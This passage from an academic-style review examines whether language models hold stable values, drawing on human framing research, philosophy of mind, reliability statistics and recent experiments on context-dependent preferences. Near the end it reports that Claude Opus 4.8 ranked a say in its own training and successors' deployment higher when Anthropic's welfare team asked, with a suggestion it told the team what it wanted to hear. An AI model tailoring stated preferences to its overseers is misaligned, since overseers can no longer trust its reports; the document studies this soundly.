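The benchmark didn't test the changes that caused most of the instability elsewhere, so these results do not show that a purpose-built instrument removes framing instability. The options always appeared in the same order, and nobody reworded the scenarios. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that favours second options would therefore look secular and emancipative in every role and both languages, and part of the stable ranking could reflect how strongly each model favours them. The benchmark's paper claims that the procedure is robust to incidental changes in prompt formulation, which is a stronger claim than these tests support.

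Writing new material for models does not guarantee steadier answers. *STONIC* also uses scenarios, and GLM-4.7 gave three different answers to one of its social situations. In the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, the original human wording worked better than a paraphrase. According to *GYROval*, restoring the original wording of their least stable question reduced the ratio of noise to differences between models from 1.45 to 0.95, just enough to pass their test.

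### Whether blaming the instrument protects the belief in values

Someone who believes that models have values can blame any unstable result on the questionnaire, and can do so again with every new questionnaire, just as others blame a poor prompt or another character. No result could then count against the belief.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop tests specific to it. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of zero would not show that the robot had died. If this objection rules out unstable scores on a human questionnaire as evidence that a model lacks values, it also rules out stable scores as evidence that it has them. That applies to the cluster of models on Schwartz's ten values in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, at least until someone shows that the scores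 mean the same thing in models as in people.

Sühr and colleagues also describe how to make such claims testable. They follow the psychologist Paul Meehl, who thought that a theory gains support when a prediction succeeds that would probably have failed if the theory were false. Finding that a model's average personality scores resemble a person's does not meet this standard. Human averages are often near the midpoint, and a model that gives the same answer to every item can also average near the midpoint because some items are reverse-scored.

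Agreement between a new test and an old one is also weak evidence that the new test is valid, because both may have the same fault. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a new intelligence benchmark whose scores correlate with scores on older ones. All of these benchmarks might measure little more than how much computation developers used to train each model.

A new instrument therefore has to predict something that the old one did not. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how readily chatbots put a user's welfare above the user's stated wishes. She writes balanced items, varies the order of the options and scores 20 models. She then predicts how the models will behave on a different kind of task, such as which ones will add unrequested rest days when planning a week for someone who insists on working every night. If her scores predict this better than the old questionnaire, and better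 than the models' general ability or response habits, she has some evidence that the old instrument was at fault. If careful new instruments repeatedly predict nothing new, blaming the instruments becomes much less plausible.

A researcher also has to decide what counts as one respondent. Sühr and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since some researchers treat a model as an individual and others treat it as a population. If a model is a population of characters, a single score could fail to describe any of them, however good the questions are.

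## How much consistency having a value requires

People also change their answers to value questions when only the wording changes, and hardly anyone concludes that people have no values. Anyone who infers from framing instability that a language model lacks values therefore needs a standard of consistency that people meet and the model fails. The four views differ partly in that standard, so researchers who hold different views could accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether the model has values.

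### Framing effects in people

The best-known example is the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose A. Another 155 students read about the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Under C, 400 people would die. D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it has the same outcome as A. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

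No student answered both versions, so the percentages don't show how many would have switched. If the two groups were alike, the share who would have switched could be anywhere from 50% (72 minus 22) to 94% (72 plus 22). Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between groups therefore cannot establish how far framing changes moral judgments, and they ran a study in which each person judged both versions.

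The disease problem is an extreme case. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with almost 50,000 participants, that described the same options by either their good or their bad outcomes. Where separate groups saw the two descriptions, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. At 0.22, a random person from the group whose description favours an option will rate it higher than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if framing had no effect. On the same scale, the effect in the disease problem is about 1.2.

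Expertise doesn't seem to reduce framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky program when the options were described in terms of deaths and 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. Among the others, the figures were 83% and 43%. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on such problems.

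Some of these shifts may be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make A better than C. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the same wording had less effect on participants who had just answered a similar problem with the opposite framing.

People's moral judgments can change even when the question stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. They asked again about a week later, changing only the characters' names. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. In one dilemma 10% of participants moved to the opposite side of the scale, and in another 20% did. In a related study, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found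 that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain such shifts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that people whose judgments change arbitrarily seem to have no underlying moral values guiding them. This applies the no-values argument to people, although most of their participants did not change sides.

### The dispute over unstable survey answers

Political scientists have argued about unstable survey answers since the 1960s. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, while random answers would have produced about 10. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which would be odd if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many respondents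 had no attitude on these issues and answered more or less at random, while a minority held firm opinions.

Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews in 1975 and disagreed. If each answer combines a lasting attitude with random error, a person's answers will match poorly even if the attitude never changes, and the match will not get worse with time. After correcting for error, he estimated that the attitudes themselves were very stable. He blamed the error mainly on vague questions.

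A simple version of each account fits the figure of 13 in 20, or 65%. On Converse's account, 30% of people might never change sides while the other 70% pick a side at random each time, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. On Achen's, everyone might have a lasting leaning and answer in line with it about 77% of the time, since 0.77² + 0.23² is also about 0.65. Under both versions, 47.5% of people would stay on one side throughout three interviews. Over ten interviews, 30% would do so under the first version and about 8% under the second.

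A person asked the same question ten times will remember it, but researchers can ask a language model hundreds of times in separate conversations and compare its consistency across questions. Converse's account fits better if the model always gives the same answer to some questions and splits evenly on the rest, while Achen's fits better if it leans one way on nearly every question but often gives a different answer. The chat models that Moore and colleagues tested were consistent on women's rights and inconsistent on euthanasia, much as their human participants were. This looks closer to Converse's division, though it is between topics rather than people.

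Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject an assumption behind Achen's correction, that most people have opinions as specific as the questions. They argue that most people are internally conflicted about most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads. Suppose a woman has six considerations in favour of euthanasia and four against, and a question brings three of the ten to mind at random. If she answers with the majority of the three, her chance of supporting euthanasia is 67%. If an earlier question about pressure on elderly patients has already brought one consideration against to mind, and only the other two are random, her chance falls to 42%. Her ten considerations have not changed, and if she recalled all of them she would support euthanasia every time.

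The psychologist Paul Slovic went further in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), arguing that people often construct a preference while they answer. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found that many people choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but ask a higher price to sell the second. One explanation is that people pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing. Averaging the two answers would not reveal which bet such a person "really" prefers. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 participants that the method of asking could also change which of two acts people judged more moral. People can therefore be inconsistent in the same way as GLM-4.7, which rated one response highest but preferred another in every pairing.

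### How far the comparison with people goes

Converse's position corresponds to the no-values view. Achen's calculation fits the elicitation view because it recovers a lasting attitude from noisy answers, but he blames the questions for the noise, which fits the measurement view. Zaller and Feldman's theory resembles the characters view, because people draw each answer from a mixture and the question affects what they draw. Slovic's position falls between the no-values and elicitation views. People may have no stored preferences, but they could still construct similar ones each time from lasting commitments.

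The resemblance to the characters view is only partial. A person's considerations are mostly things that matter to her, so her wavering shows that she cares about both sides. But a network can produce an argument that would not influence the Assistant. If the network's answers vary because it is playing different roles, they may be more like survey responses from a divided population than the answers of one ambivalent person.

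People also remember their earlier answers and may try to be consistent with them, which could be why Schwitzgebel and Cushman found weaker framing effects on the second problem. A model that gets each version of a problem in a new conversation has no earlier answer to be consistent with. A fair comparison would either give both versions to the model in one conversation and to each person in one session, or give each version to the model in a separate conversation and to a separate group of people.

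The most important difference between nurses and language models is the other evidence we have about their values. We believe nurses care about their patients because of what we have seen them do over years, including when it required sacrifice, not because of how they answer the disease problem. Nurses have values even though framing changes their answers, so unstable answers alone can't rule values out. But a model with equally unstable answers doesn't necessarily have values, because we may lack the other evidence that settles the question for nurses.

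### What three philosophical theories require

Theories of belief and desire differ over what that other evidence has to be. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply several of these theories to language models and consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. GPT-4o is a good test case. When forced to choose, it ranked countries by the worth of their people's lives, but it always picked "No preference" when that was an option.

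Dispositionalists hold that to have an attitude is to be disposed to behave in the appropriate ways. On this theory, GPT-4o values lives equally if it tends to treat them equally across many situations, such as when it plans disaster relief, ranks patients on a hospital waiting list or answers a survey. GPT-4o shows a different disposition in each of the two question formats, and both may be lasting. Whether it has the value depends on which disposition extends to these other tasks. If it treated people equally in some tasks and unequally in others, it might only partly have the value. Schwitzgebel has defended such in-between cases for human beliefs.

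Representationalists hold that having a value requires an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour. Unstable answers don't directly rule out such a state, because a state that represents lives as unequal in worth might drive the forced choices while a trained habit of neutrality blocks its effect when a neutral option is available. But finding a state that represents lives this way would not be enough to show that the model values them unequally. GPT-4o could represent how much newspapers care about deaths in different countries without caring more about some deaths itself, just as a shopkeeper can know what a painting would sell for without wanting it. Goldstein and Levinstein also question whether an internal state can count as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour stably across prompts. Still, they expect the question to become easier to settle under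 representationalism than under interpretationism, since researchers can examine everything that happens inside a network.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give three criteria for a good explanation in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Its predictions must be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances that can be specified independently, and be easy to derive. "She wants coffee" meets these criteria, since it predicts that she will stop wanting it after several cups and may want it again tomorrow. "The apple wants to fall" does not, because we can tell when the apple wants to fall only by seeing it fall.

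This theory allows some inconsistency. People make slips of the tongue and still have beliefs, and Lederman and Mahowald think a model can likewise contradict itself in places. But if its answers were radically inconsistent on every subject, the hypothesis that it had beliefs would predict nothing. They set no threshold, and how much consistency is enough may depend on the rival explanations.

There are at least three possible explanations for GPT-4o's answers. It may value all lives equally, which would predict the neutral answers but not the ranking. It may value some countries' people more, which would predict only the ranking. Or it may take a neutral option when there is one and otherwise follow associations in its training text, which fits both results but was framed to fit them. To separate the first two explanations, a researcher could ask GPT-4o to divide a relief budget between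 two equally damaged cities in different countries. It should split the money evenly if it values all lives equally, and give more to the city in the higher-ranked country if it values that country's people more. Anyone who prefers the third explanation would have to say in advance whether the budget task offers a neutral option.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to reconcile instability with real desires. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. That would explain contradictions between conversations, but such short-lived desires would not be values in the sense used here. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce the different answers. But if the only sign that an answer pleases users is that the model gave it, this goal predicts nothing, just like the apple's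 desire to fall. With an independent measure of what pleases users, such as ratings from users with known opinions, it could predict which answers will change for which users.

### Character traits and if–then patterns

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about conduct rather than answers. Gilbert Harman, in 1999, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), used psychological experiments to argue against broad traits such as honesty and compassion. In one, by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. In another, from the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found that schoolchildren's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted their honesty in another, with correlations of roughly 0.2. Harman doubted that character traits exist at all, while Doris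 accepted narrow ones, such as honesty in a particular kind of test.

Hurry is part of the context rather than the format, and it may have given the hurried students a reason to act differently, because they were late for someone who was expecting them. Low correlations between single situations are also compatible with a strong general tendency. If behaviour in single situations correlates at 0.2, then by the formula for Cronbach's alpha a child's average over 20 situations should correlate at about 0.83 with the average over 20 others. The elicitation view relies on this reasoning and shares its limit, which is that the average predicts other averages well but predicts poorly what the child will do next.

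Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda gave a different reply in 1995, based on observations of children at a summer camp. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, one mainly when other children teased him and the other mainly when adults warned him. Each child's pattern tended to recur over the summer. Mischel and Shoda argued that such patterns, of the form "if this situation, then that response", are a stable part of personality, even though they would seem inconsistent to an observer who looked only for the same behaviour in every situation.

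GPT-4o stays neutral when it can and otherwise ranks countries. But any program that always gives the same output for the same input has perfectly stable if–then patterns like this one, even if it only looks up its replies in a table, so this kind of stability is too easy to achieve. A pattern counts for more if it extends to new situations that a researcher has classified in advance. To be evidence of a value, it should also depend on features that bear on the choice, such as whether a patient who asks to stop treatment is lucid. A model that says yes whenever "yes" is the first option is not expressing a value, however reliably it does so. People have similar habits. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) describe a long record of survey answers that changed with the order of the options.

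### Five standards applied to the same answers

These disputes suggest at least five standards, and the same data meet some of them but not others. The table shows how each standard applies to the disease problem and to GPT-4o's answers about lives in different countries.

| Standard | People in the disease problem | GPT-4o on lives in different countries |
|---|---|---|
| Answers never change with wording or format | Fail | Fails |
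| Answers change no more than people's do | Pass by definition | Unknown without people's answers in both formats |
| Answers combined over many prompts show a lasting leaning | Near an even split over both frames (47% chose the certain option) | Depends on how many of the prompts allow neutrality |
| Answers follow a stable if–then pattern | Pass: cautious about gains, risk-taking about losses | Passes, but the condition is the list of options |
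| Ascribing the value predicts new behaviour better than rival explanations do | Fail for a fixed preference between the programs, but probably pass for caring about lives | Undecided until researchers test other tasks |

Requiring a model's answers to stay the same under every framing is too strict a test for having values, since people would fail it. Tversky and Kahneman treat this invariance as a requirement of rational choice, but a person can choose irrationally between things she cares about. Comparing a model's consistency with that of people avoids this problem, but it assumes that people have values on the topic, which Converse denied for many political questions. A model could be as consistent as people about euthanasia simply because neither has a settled view.

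Combining a model's answers to different prompts makes sense if the model has one preference and the prompts shift its answers away from that preference in different directions. But if different ways of asking construct different preferences, as Slovic thought, the combined result is misleading because it depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher chose. Counting if–then patterns as consistent avoids that problem, but requires limits on which conditions are allowed.

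In practice, prediction is the most demanding standard, but it tolerates some inconsistency and applies to one value at a time. The students' choices in the disease problem are poor evidence of a settled preference for either program. But if the students care about lives, almost all of them should reject a third program that saved nobody, in either frame. A model's instability could likewise rule out a precise ranking of countries without ruling out a broader concern for human life. Researchers also have to test a value against other explanations, because one that predicts a model's choices better than coin tosses may still predict them worse than a habit of agreeing or the model's knowledge of common opinion.

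## Whether the shifts are noise, format effects or responses to context

A model might score 0.8 on benevolence under one prompt and 0.6 under another. The drop could be chance, the effect of a format that lowers every score, or a change in how highly the model ranks benevolence. Neither the two scores nor a single measure of instability can show which it is. Nguyen and Ahmad's noise figure, for example, combines variation across random seeds with variation across prompts, so it doesn't show why a model's answers vary.

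### Four sources of variation

Lee Cronbach, the psychologist behind Cronbach's alpha, and his colleagues published a method for separating such sources in 1972, known as generalizability theory. To apply it here, a researcher scores one model on Schwartz's ten values in several formats and runs every prompt several times. Each score is then a sum:

score = overall average + value effect + overall format effect + interaction + noise

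Suppose a model scores 0.8 on benevolence and 0.4 on power when it rates statements. If another format gives 0.9 and 0.5, both scores rise by 0.1, which is an overall format effect. If it gives 0.7 and 0.5 instead, the average stays at 0.6 but the gap halves. This is an interaction, because the effect of the format differs between the two values. Differences between runs of the same prompt are noise. The value effect is the amount by which the benevolence score exceeds the model's average score across all the formats.

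The researcher first estimates the noise from the spread among repeated runs. She then averages the runs and subtracts from each score the parts that its value and its format each explain. The remainder is the interaction plus leftover noise, which she can subtract because she has already estimated its size. She gets the other two variances from the spread of the format averages and the spread of the value averages, corrected in the same way.

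A researcher needs to run each prompt more than once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that language models grade, uses three runs because a single run can't separate the interaction from the noise. She also has to test every value in every format. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how altered prompts affect scores on ability tests, gives each question its own set of alterations. This design can measure prompt sensitivity, but it can't show whether an alteration would have shifted all the questions equally or only some.

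### A worked example

Let the variances be 0.04 for differences between the values, 0.03 for the overall format effect, 0.01 for the interaction and 0.02 for noise. A format that adds the same amount to every value leaves their order unchanged, so only the interaction and the noise can disturb the ranking. The reliability of a ranking from one prompt in one format is:

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.57

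If the researcher averages ten formats, with one run in each, the interaction and the noise shrink to a tenth:

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.001 + 0.002) = 0.93

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, scores from single prompts in two different formats would put about 69% of pairs of values in the same order. Scores averaged over two separate sets of ten formats would do so for about 88% of pairs.

Absolute scores are less reliable because the overall format effect also counts as error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) defines a separate coefficient for absolute scores, which counts every effect that doesn't involve the thing being measured as error. In the example, this adds 0.03 to the denominator for one format and 0.003 for ten.

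| What the researcher averages | Reliability of the ranking | Reliability of the absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| One run in one format | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Ten runs in one format | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| One run in each of ten formats | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Repeating one prompt helps much less than varying the format. Even with unlimited repeats, the reliability of the ranking can't exceed 0.80, because the interaction stays at 0.01.

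The overall format effect matters when a researcher compares a model's scores with a fixed threshold or with human scores from a different format. Its standard deviation in the example is 0.17, so a format could easily make a model look 0.17 more traditional, more hedonistic and more benevolent than some country's population. Forced choices between outcomes avoid this problem because every win for one outcome is a loss for another, which keeps the average win rate at 50%. Any lasting format effect on such data must therefore be an interaction between format and outcome.

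### What a reliable average leaves open

A reliability of 0.93 means that another ten formats of the same kind would produce nearly the same ranking, but it doesn't explain the ranking. The variance of 0.04 includes the effect of anything that separates the values in every format. For example, if the items about benevolence describe more likeable people than the items about power, a model that merely tends to approve of likeable descriptions will rank benevolence higher in all ten formats.

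The calculation also assumes that the ten formats measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the same task, answer format and scoring. By that rule, a researcher could average ten wordings of a rating question but shouldn't include pairwise choices and free text in the average. GLM-4.7's three conflicting answers would therefore stay separate, no matter how reliably the model repeated them.

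The four views differ in what they expect such an analysis to find:

- On the no-values view, the differences between values should be small once the researcher has removed habits such as approving of likeable wording, and format and noise should account for most of the rest.
- On the elicitation view, the differences between values should persist across formats, with interactions that follow no particular pattern and so average out.
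- On the measurement view, human questionnaires should produce large format effects and interactions, and better instruments should produce smaller ones.
- On the characters view, the interactions should be large and patterned, because the mixture formula predicts shared shifts.

The size of the interaction isn't enough to choose between the elicitation view and the characters view, because a variance of 0.01 could come from small unrelated disturbances or from one shared pattern that returns whenever the model writes in a certain style.

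### The same choices in five writing tasks

In June 2026, Trhlik and colleagues looked for patterned shifts by varying the task around a choice. They presented the same choices as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They named the task in a line before the question and, in a line after the options, told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it picked A or B. The main patterns also appeared when models had to answer immediately with a single token.

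The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they made over 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy, had more or less factual answers. The researchers tested all 300 combinations of model, question and pair of contexts for a difference in the choices. The difference was significant in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices shifted in 33 of its 60 combinations and Llama 3.1 8B's in 15.

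To check whether other changes would have the same effect as context, they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased prompts and with different temperatures. Paraphrasing produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons, and temperature in 8 of 150, which is no more than chance would produce. Context had produced one in 22 of 60 comparisons for the same model. Thirty comparisons are too few to measure the effect of paraphrasing precisely, and the effect may differ in the other four models, but context clearly had the larger effect in this one.

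The shifts also had a direction. Compared with their own averages, all five models in the new experiment moved towards the Global North, broadly the richer countries, when they answered the bare question, and towards the Global South when they wrote a vlog. On matters of taste, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the South, and the average gap between northern and southern countries varied by 1.9 places out of 15, depending on the context. Francisco Kerche and colleagues had earlier reported that GPT-4o mini systematically favours the Global North, and had described this as a built-in feature of such models.

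Random sampling would not push five models from four developers in the same direction. If the models' choices were only noise, the shifts should also have been no more common between tasks than between temperatures. These results count against the view that models lack values and answer arbitrarily, but they are compatible with the view that a model has no preferences of its own and follows whatever associations a task brings up.

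### How far the utilities moved

The second experiment repeated the work of Mazeika and colleagues on a smaller scale. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each context, and the researchers fitted a separate utility model for each context. The outcomes concerned human lives in seven regions, money, animals, AI systems gaining resources, the model's own shutdown or modification, and world events such as a nuclear war.

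The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across contexts. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, and an outcome moved by an average of 2.5 places out of 50. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing one human death above preventing AI self-modification for all seven regions in the bare question, the news article and the Reddit post. It ranked preventing self-modification higher for six of the seven regions in the school essay and for two in the vlog.

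Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context matters most where answers have the least objective basis. Within the category of human life, the average correlation between contexts was 0.88, compared with 0.96 for world events. However, a correlation also depends on how widely the outcomes' utilities vary. Suppose the utilities of all 50 outcomes have a variance of 1 and a change of context disturbs each of them with a variance of 0.04. The correlation is then 1/1.04, or 0.96. If the utilities of outcomes about human life have a variance of only 0.3, the same disturbance gives 0.3/0.34, or 0.88. Context could therefore disturb the models' utilities for lives no more than their other utilities, and the order of the lives could be less stable only because the models assign nearly equal utility to saving people in different regions.

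That would suggest that the models have a coarse ranking that persists across tasks, and that the task determines the result of many close comparisons, much as the order of the options did for GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car. The shifts still wouldn't be harmless, since a developer may care a great deal whether a model ranks one region's people slightly above another's.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates, the ratios between the utilities of two outcomes. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate at which models traded money against human life changed by a factor of 1.89.

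A factor of 2.47 overstates the typical change, partly because it compares the extremes of five contexts, and even five noisy estimates of one fixed ratio would differ. Between two contexts, the researchers put the typical shift at a factor of 1.55. The ratios also depend on the zero point, which the researchers set at the utility of "no change" in every context. Suppose two outcomes lie 2 and 1 above that point, a ratio of 2. If a vlog makes "no change" more attractive by 0.5 and affects nothing else, the outcomes lie 1.5 and 0.5 above it, and the ratio becomes 3. The exchange rate has risen by half, although the model's preference between the two outcomes hasn't changed. Exchange rates are therefore a poor guide to what a model values unless the zero point has been shown to be stable.

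### The bare question as a context

Most researchers who measure models' preferences ask the question without any surrounding context and treat the answer as the model's real preference. Trhlik and colleagues found little reason to give that answer special status. In the utility experiment, the bare question differed from the other contexts more than any except the Reddit post. When answering it, the models reasoned formally, as in a school essay, and hedged more than in any other context. They also reached a verdict later than in news articles, where they typically did so about halfway through their reasoning.

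Mazeika and colleagues placed their question after a long software-engineering task and found that the utilities hardly changed, but the question wasn't part of that task. Unlike a request to choose *for* a news article, the task gave the model no information about what the choice was for. The ranking could therefore be robust to unrelated text and still apply only when someone asks an AI an abstract question.

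An advocate of the elicitation view might suggest averaging over tasks, but the result depends on which tasks are included. Including more vlogs, for example, would move the models' average towards the Global South. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants to know how a model behaves in use, because they can weight the tasks by how often users request them. But that average describes the model's typical output and need not be a preference the model has in any single conversation.

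### A different speaker or a different job

On the characters view, a request for a Reddit post makes the model likely to write as a different speaker, one who shares the attitudes of people who post on Reddit. Alternatively, the same Assistant may apply one set of values to different jobs, as a lawyer with settled convictions writes differently for a court and for a newspaper. Anthropic wants this latter flexibility. *Claude’s values across models and languages* says that the company tries to cultivate "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". If it has succeeded, its models' answers ought to shift with some tasks.

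The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers leave open whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. They chose writing tasks over assigned personas because a task doesn't tell the model to be someone else. But the vlog task comes close to that, because the model writes a first-person script for the user to deliver. A model that picks a country for the script may be predicting the user's taste, in which case the choice shouldn't be counted as the Assistant's own.

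The factual questions are a problem for both explanations. A new speaker or a new job is not a good reason to change one's mind about which country has the higher life expectancy. Yet 31% of the comparisons on the two factual questions showed a significant shift, compared with 40% on matters of taste. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted more often on the factual questions (14 of 20 comparisons) than on matters of taste (19 of 40). The factual shifts were smaller in one respect, since the gap between northern and southern countries moved by only 0.4 places. But they show that a task can change a model's choices without involving its values, perhaps by changing which facts come up in the reasoning or how carefully the model checks them. Some of the shifts in the value questions could have the same cause.

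If the shifts happen because the model changes speaker, each speaker's values should at least be stable. Kovač and colleagues, who had earlier described models as superpositions of perspectives, tested this in *Stick to your Role!* (2024). They gave models the Portrait Values Questionnaire after simulated conversations on different topics and measured two kinds of stability. Ipsative stability is how consistently one respondent ranks its own values, which corresponds to the reliability of the ranking in the example with ten values. Rank-order stability is how consistently respondents keep their places relative to one another, for example whether the one who cares most about tradition after one conversation still does after another.

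Some families of models, including Mistral and GPT-3.5, were consistently more stable than others, such as Llama 2 and Phi. When the researchers told models to play characters, however, rank-order stability was low, and it fell further as the conversation grew longer. So at least in models of that generation, a character set up by a prompt did not reliably keep its values when the subject changed. This weakens the idea that each speaker in the mixture has firm values and only the choice of speaker varies. The result is weaker evidence about the Assistant, a character that training establishes far more thoroughly than a prompt can.

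### When the person asking changes

Developers have begun to test whether a model's responses also depend on who is asking. Anthropic does this in some of its system cards, the test reports it publishes when it releases a model. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic reported in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model's pairwise preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. The test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's own welfare.

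The card for Claude Opus 4.8, from the following month, contains a more specific result, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Opus 4.8 Part 2*. Anthropic had the model rank possible changes to its circumstances, such as being able to end conversations. When the questions came from Anthropic's model welfare team, its top two choices were a say in its training and a say in the deployment of its successors. When the questions didn't mention Anthropic, those two fell to ninth and twelfth, and consultation about red-teaming (testing in which people try to make the model misbehave) rose by nine places. The ability to end conversations, continued deployment and better memory ranked low in both versions.

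Anthropic's explanation relies on the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic wasn't mentioned, Opus 4.8 treated a say in training as speculative because it was unclear whether its views would have any influence. If this is right, the two versions offer different choices, and a consistent preference could produce both rankings. An employee who would love to help set company policy has more reason to be interested when the director asks than when a stranger does. Mowshowitz points out that such offers are always speculative, and that the model may have told the welfare team what the team wanted to hear.

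The model's stated reasons can't settle this, because a model that adapts its answers to the asker may adapt its reasons too. One test would be to have the question come from an outside auditor who could grant every item on the list and whose messages showed an interest in the model's memory but not its training. If Anthropic is right, the model should again rank a say in training first. If Mowshowitz's suspicion is right, it should rank memory higher than it did for the welfare team.

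## Whether stated values match choices, free text and conduct

If Opus 4.8 adapts its reasons to whoever is asking, more questions will only produce more statements that it may have adapted. Researchers can instead compare a model's stated values with its choices, its free-text answers and its conduct on tasks. They need these comparisons anyway, because a value in the sense used here has to guide conduct.

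### Several traits and several methods

A model that tends to give high numbers can give consistent answers across a questionnaire for that reason alone, but this tendency can't affect a task in which the model picks one of two actions. If models that score high on benevolence in the questionnaire also choose the kinder action more often, the tendency doesn't explain the match, but a real difference in benevolence might.

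In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and examines the correlations among all the scores. Scores for the same trait should correlate across methods (convergent validity), and scores for different traits should correlate less (discriminant validity). If scores for different traits correlate just as strongly, they may reflect something general, such as how closely each model follows instructions.

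Suppose a researcher scores many models on benevolence and power, using both a questionnaire and a choice task. In every score, 30% of the variance between models comes from the value, 50% from a habit tied to the method and 20% from noise. The two values are unrelated to each other, and so are the two habits. The correlations would then be:

| Scores compared | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
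| Benevolence on the questionnaire, taken twice | 0.8 |
| Benevolence and power, both on the questionnaire | 0.5 |
| Benevolence on the questionnaire and in the choice task | 0.3 |
| Benevolence on the questionnaire and power in the choice task | 0 |

The questionnaire gives similar results both times mostly because the models repeat the same habit. The other correlations show this, since two unrelated values measured by one questionnaire correlate more strongly than one value measured by two methods. The correlation of 0.3 is still evidence that the models differ in benevolence, because neither the habits nor the noise could have produced it.

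Agreement between methods is stronger evidence of stable values when the methods differ more. A five-point scale and a seven-point scale, for example, share most of their faults. A language model also draws on the same knowledge whichever method is used. If it has learned that most people put kindness above power, it could reproduce that order in a questionnaire, a forced choice and an essay, and still not follow it when carrying out a task.

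### Ratings, choices and free answers

GLM-4.7's three conflicting answers come from the largest comparison of this kind, which Chetvergov and colleagues published in August 2026. They tested 35 configurations, 20 of chat models and 15 of base models, each with fixed settings and prompt format. The 5,144 test situations came from four existing collections and ranged from everyday quarrels to conflicts over the deployment of AI. All the models were open-weight (their developers publish the weights), so the results may not hold for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

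Like GLM-4.7, each model rated the ready-made responses one at a time on a six-step endorsement scale, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own short answer. It then chose between that answer and each ready-made response. Every pair appeared in both orders.

The ratings predicted the choices reasonably well. The researchers gave a model 1 point when it chose the response it had rated higher, 0 when it chose the other, and half a point when it had rated both the same. The median configuration averaged 0.728, compared with 0.5 for random choices. Ties pull this average towards 0.5. If a model had rated 40% of the pairs as ties, an average of 0.728 would mean that it followed its ratings in 88% of the rest.

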